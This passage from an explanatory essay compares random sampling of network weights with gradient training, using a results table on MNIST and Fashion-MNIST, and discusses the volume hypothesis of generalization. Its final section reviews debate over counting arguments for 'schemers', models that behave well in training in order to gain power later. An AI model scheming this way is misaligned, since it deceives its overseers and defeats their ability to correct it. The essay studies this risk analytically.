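2. If the estimated count for the new combination is no larger than for the current one, accept the change. If it is larger, accept with a probability equal to the current combination's count divided by the new one's.
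3. Multiply the estimated count for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72, and record the visit.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one combination contains a thousand times as many settings as another. An ordinary random walk would visit the larger one far more often, but here each visit to a combination raises its estimated count and makes the next visit less likely. The walk visits both about equally often only when their estimated counts differ by a factor of about a thousand, which matches the true ratio.

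Pakman and colleagues then used runs of up to 645 hours to find the most common test accuracy among weight settings that classify every training image correctly. The number of these settings falls so steeply at higher and lower accuracies that one drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the most common one.

The table compares this accuracy, in percent, with that of gradient training. The gradient runs used a version of Adam adapted to binary weights, with either the full dataset or a minibatch at each step. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units.

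| Training images | Network | MNIST, random | MNIST, full batch | MNIST, minibatch | Fashion, random | Fashion, full batch | Fashion, minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
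| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient training was ahead in every row, but its lead generally shrank as the data grew, from 17–30 points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

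It is not clear that full-batch training's advantage over random sampling shrinks with more training images. Every gap in accuracy shrank between 30 and 300 images, but four of the 12 grew again between 300 and 600. Gaps also tend to narrow as both methods improve, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With the base network, the absolute gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 on both datasets, but the relative gap in errors shrank only on Fashion-MNIST. There, full-batch training made 40% fewer errors than random sampling at 30 images and 28% fewer at 600. On MNIST, it made 42% fewer at 30 images and 54% fewer at 600.

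Pakman and colleagues note that binary-weight networks of this size differ from ordinary ones. Training can adjust continuous weights by small amounts, which isn't possible with binary weights. Also, 600 images is only 1% of the full MNIST training set. One would have to extrapolate a long way to conclude that the gap vanishes for ordinary training.

### A high-entropy advantage

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to the volume hypothesis. They used a variant of the same algorithm, with larger training sets and networks of up to a million continuous weights. They treated each weight as a particle in a physical system whose entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and test performance. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*,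 Zhang (2022) had already found high test accuracy among the most common solutions of a small network that classified points on a spiral.

Yang and colleagues report that, at low training loss, the most common solutions generally generalized better than those found by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough. That fits the theorem on matrix width and Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits more from width than random sampling does. But in Pakman and colleagues' table, random sampling usually did slightly better in the wider network, so the effect of width is unsettled.

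If typical solutions can generalize better than the ones SGD finds, then SGD isn't always the reason that networks generalize, and it doesn't simply pick a typical solution either. Its bias can make the result worse, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with random labels.

Fan and colleagues also used their flatness measurements, described earlier, to estimate the volume around individual solutions. If r is how far the n weights can move in a random direction, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, so small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. With 10,000 weights, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has about 10⁴³ times the volume.

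On small sets of digits or photographs, training found solutions with larger volumes than the sharper but more accurate solutions learned from more data. As the dataset grew, the less accurate solutions lost volume faster, which helps explain why training finds the more accurate ones only when it has more data. On modular arithmetic and a spiral-shaped dataset, training instead found solutions with smaller volumes than those learned from more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could have more total volume than a few large ones, which can't be seen by measuring around one solution. Their estimate also depends heavily on the few directions with the largest r, since raising r to a huge power makes the others negligible.

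### Equal accuracy isn't enough

Even a perfect match in average accuracy wouldn't show that random sampling and gradient training find the same solutions, just as it wouldn't for two optimizers. Mingard and colleagues also compared the full set of labels that networks from each method gave to a group of images, but only for groups of 100 images or fewer with two possible labels.

*The Grokked Illusion (2026)* reports that networks with equal test accuracy on modular arithmetic differed in how much later training damaged them. Some of the networks were trained with AdamW, and others were sampled with a method that favours high-entropy solutions. After both kinds had memorized additional noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test problems right, while the AdamW networks got about 75%. The sampled networks also had a higher effective rank in their attention and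 fully connected layers, both before and after the noisy data.

### Counting arguments about deceptive models

A dispute in AI safety also depends on whether the number of possible solutions predicts what training will find. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the risk that training produces a schemer, a model that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for taking this risk seriously is that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well during training, whereas a model that behaves well for its own sake needs fairly specific goals. If so, there are more kinds of schemer than of well-meaning model, and training might be more likely to produce a schemer.

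Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well in training, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to expect training to avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. Such a count fails badly in Mingard and colleagues' digit experiment. Only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible labellings of the 100 test images has three errors or fewer, yet SGD's networks averaged fewer than two errors. Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained model has a separate, well-defined goal of the kind counted in the argument.

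Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that they should have counted weight settings or programs instead of functions, because a simple function can have far more implementations than a complicated one. With this way of counting, the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalize. It becomes a version of the volume hypothesis, applied to schemers and well-meaning models instead of bad and good classifiers.

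The experiments partly support Hubinger's correction, since volume predicts what networks learn far better than a plain count of functions does. But volume predicted SGD's results poorly in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and in wide matrix models it predicts failure where gradient descent succeeds. An argument from volume therefore also needs a reason to think that gradient training favors high-volume functions in the case at hand.

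It would also need an estimate of how much of weight space schemers occupy, which none of these studies measured. Simplicity doesn't settle the question either. A schemer's goal might be simpler to represent, but the model also has to work out when and how to hide it, and Carlsmith counts this extra work against scheming. Test accuracy can't separate the schemers from the other sampled models, because schemers would also do well on ordinary tests.

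Belrose and Pope are therefore right that we can learn almost nothing about the chance of a deceptive model from counting possible goals. But this doesn't mean the chance is low. The success of neural networks on new data shows that training avoids most of the functions that fail ordinary tests, and a schemer would pass those tests.
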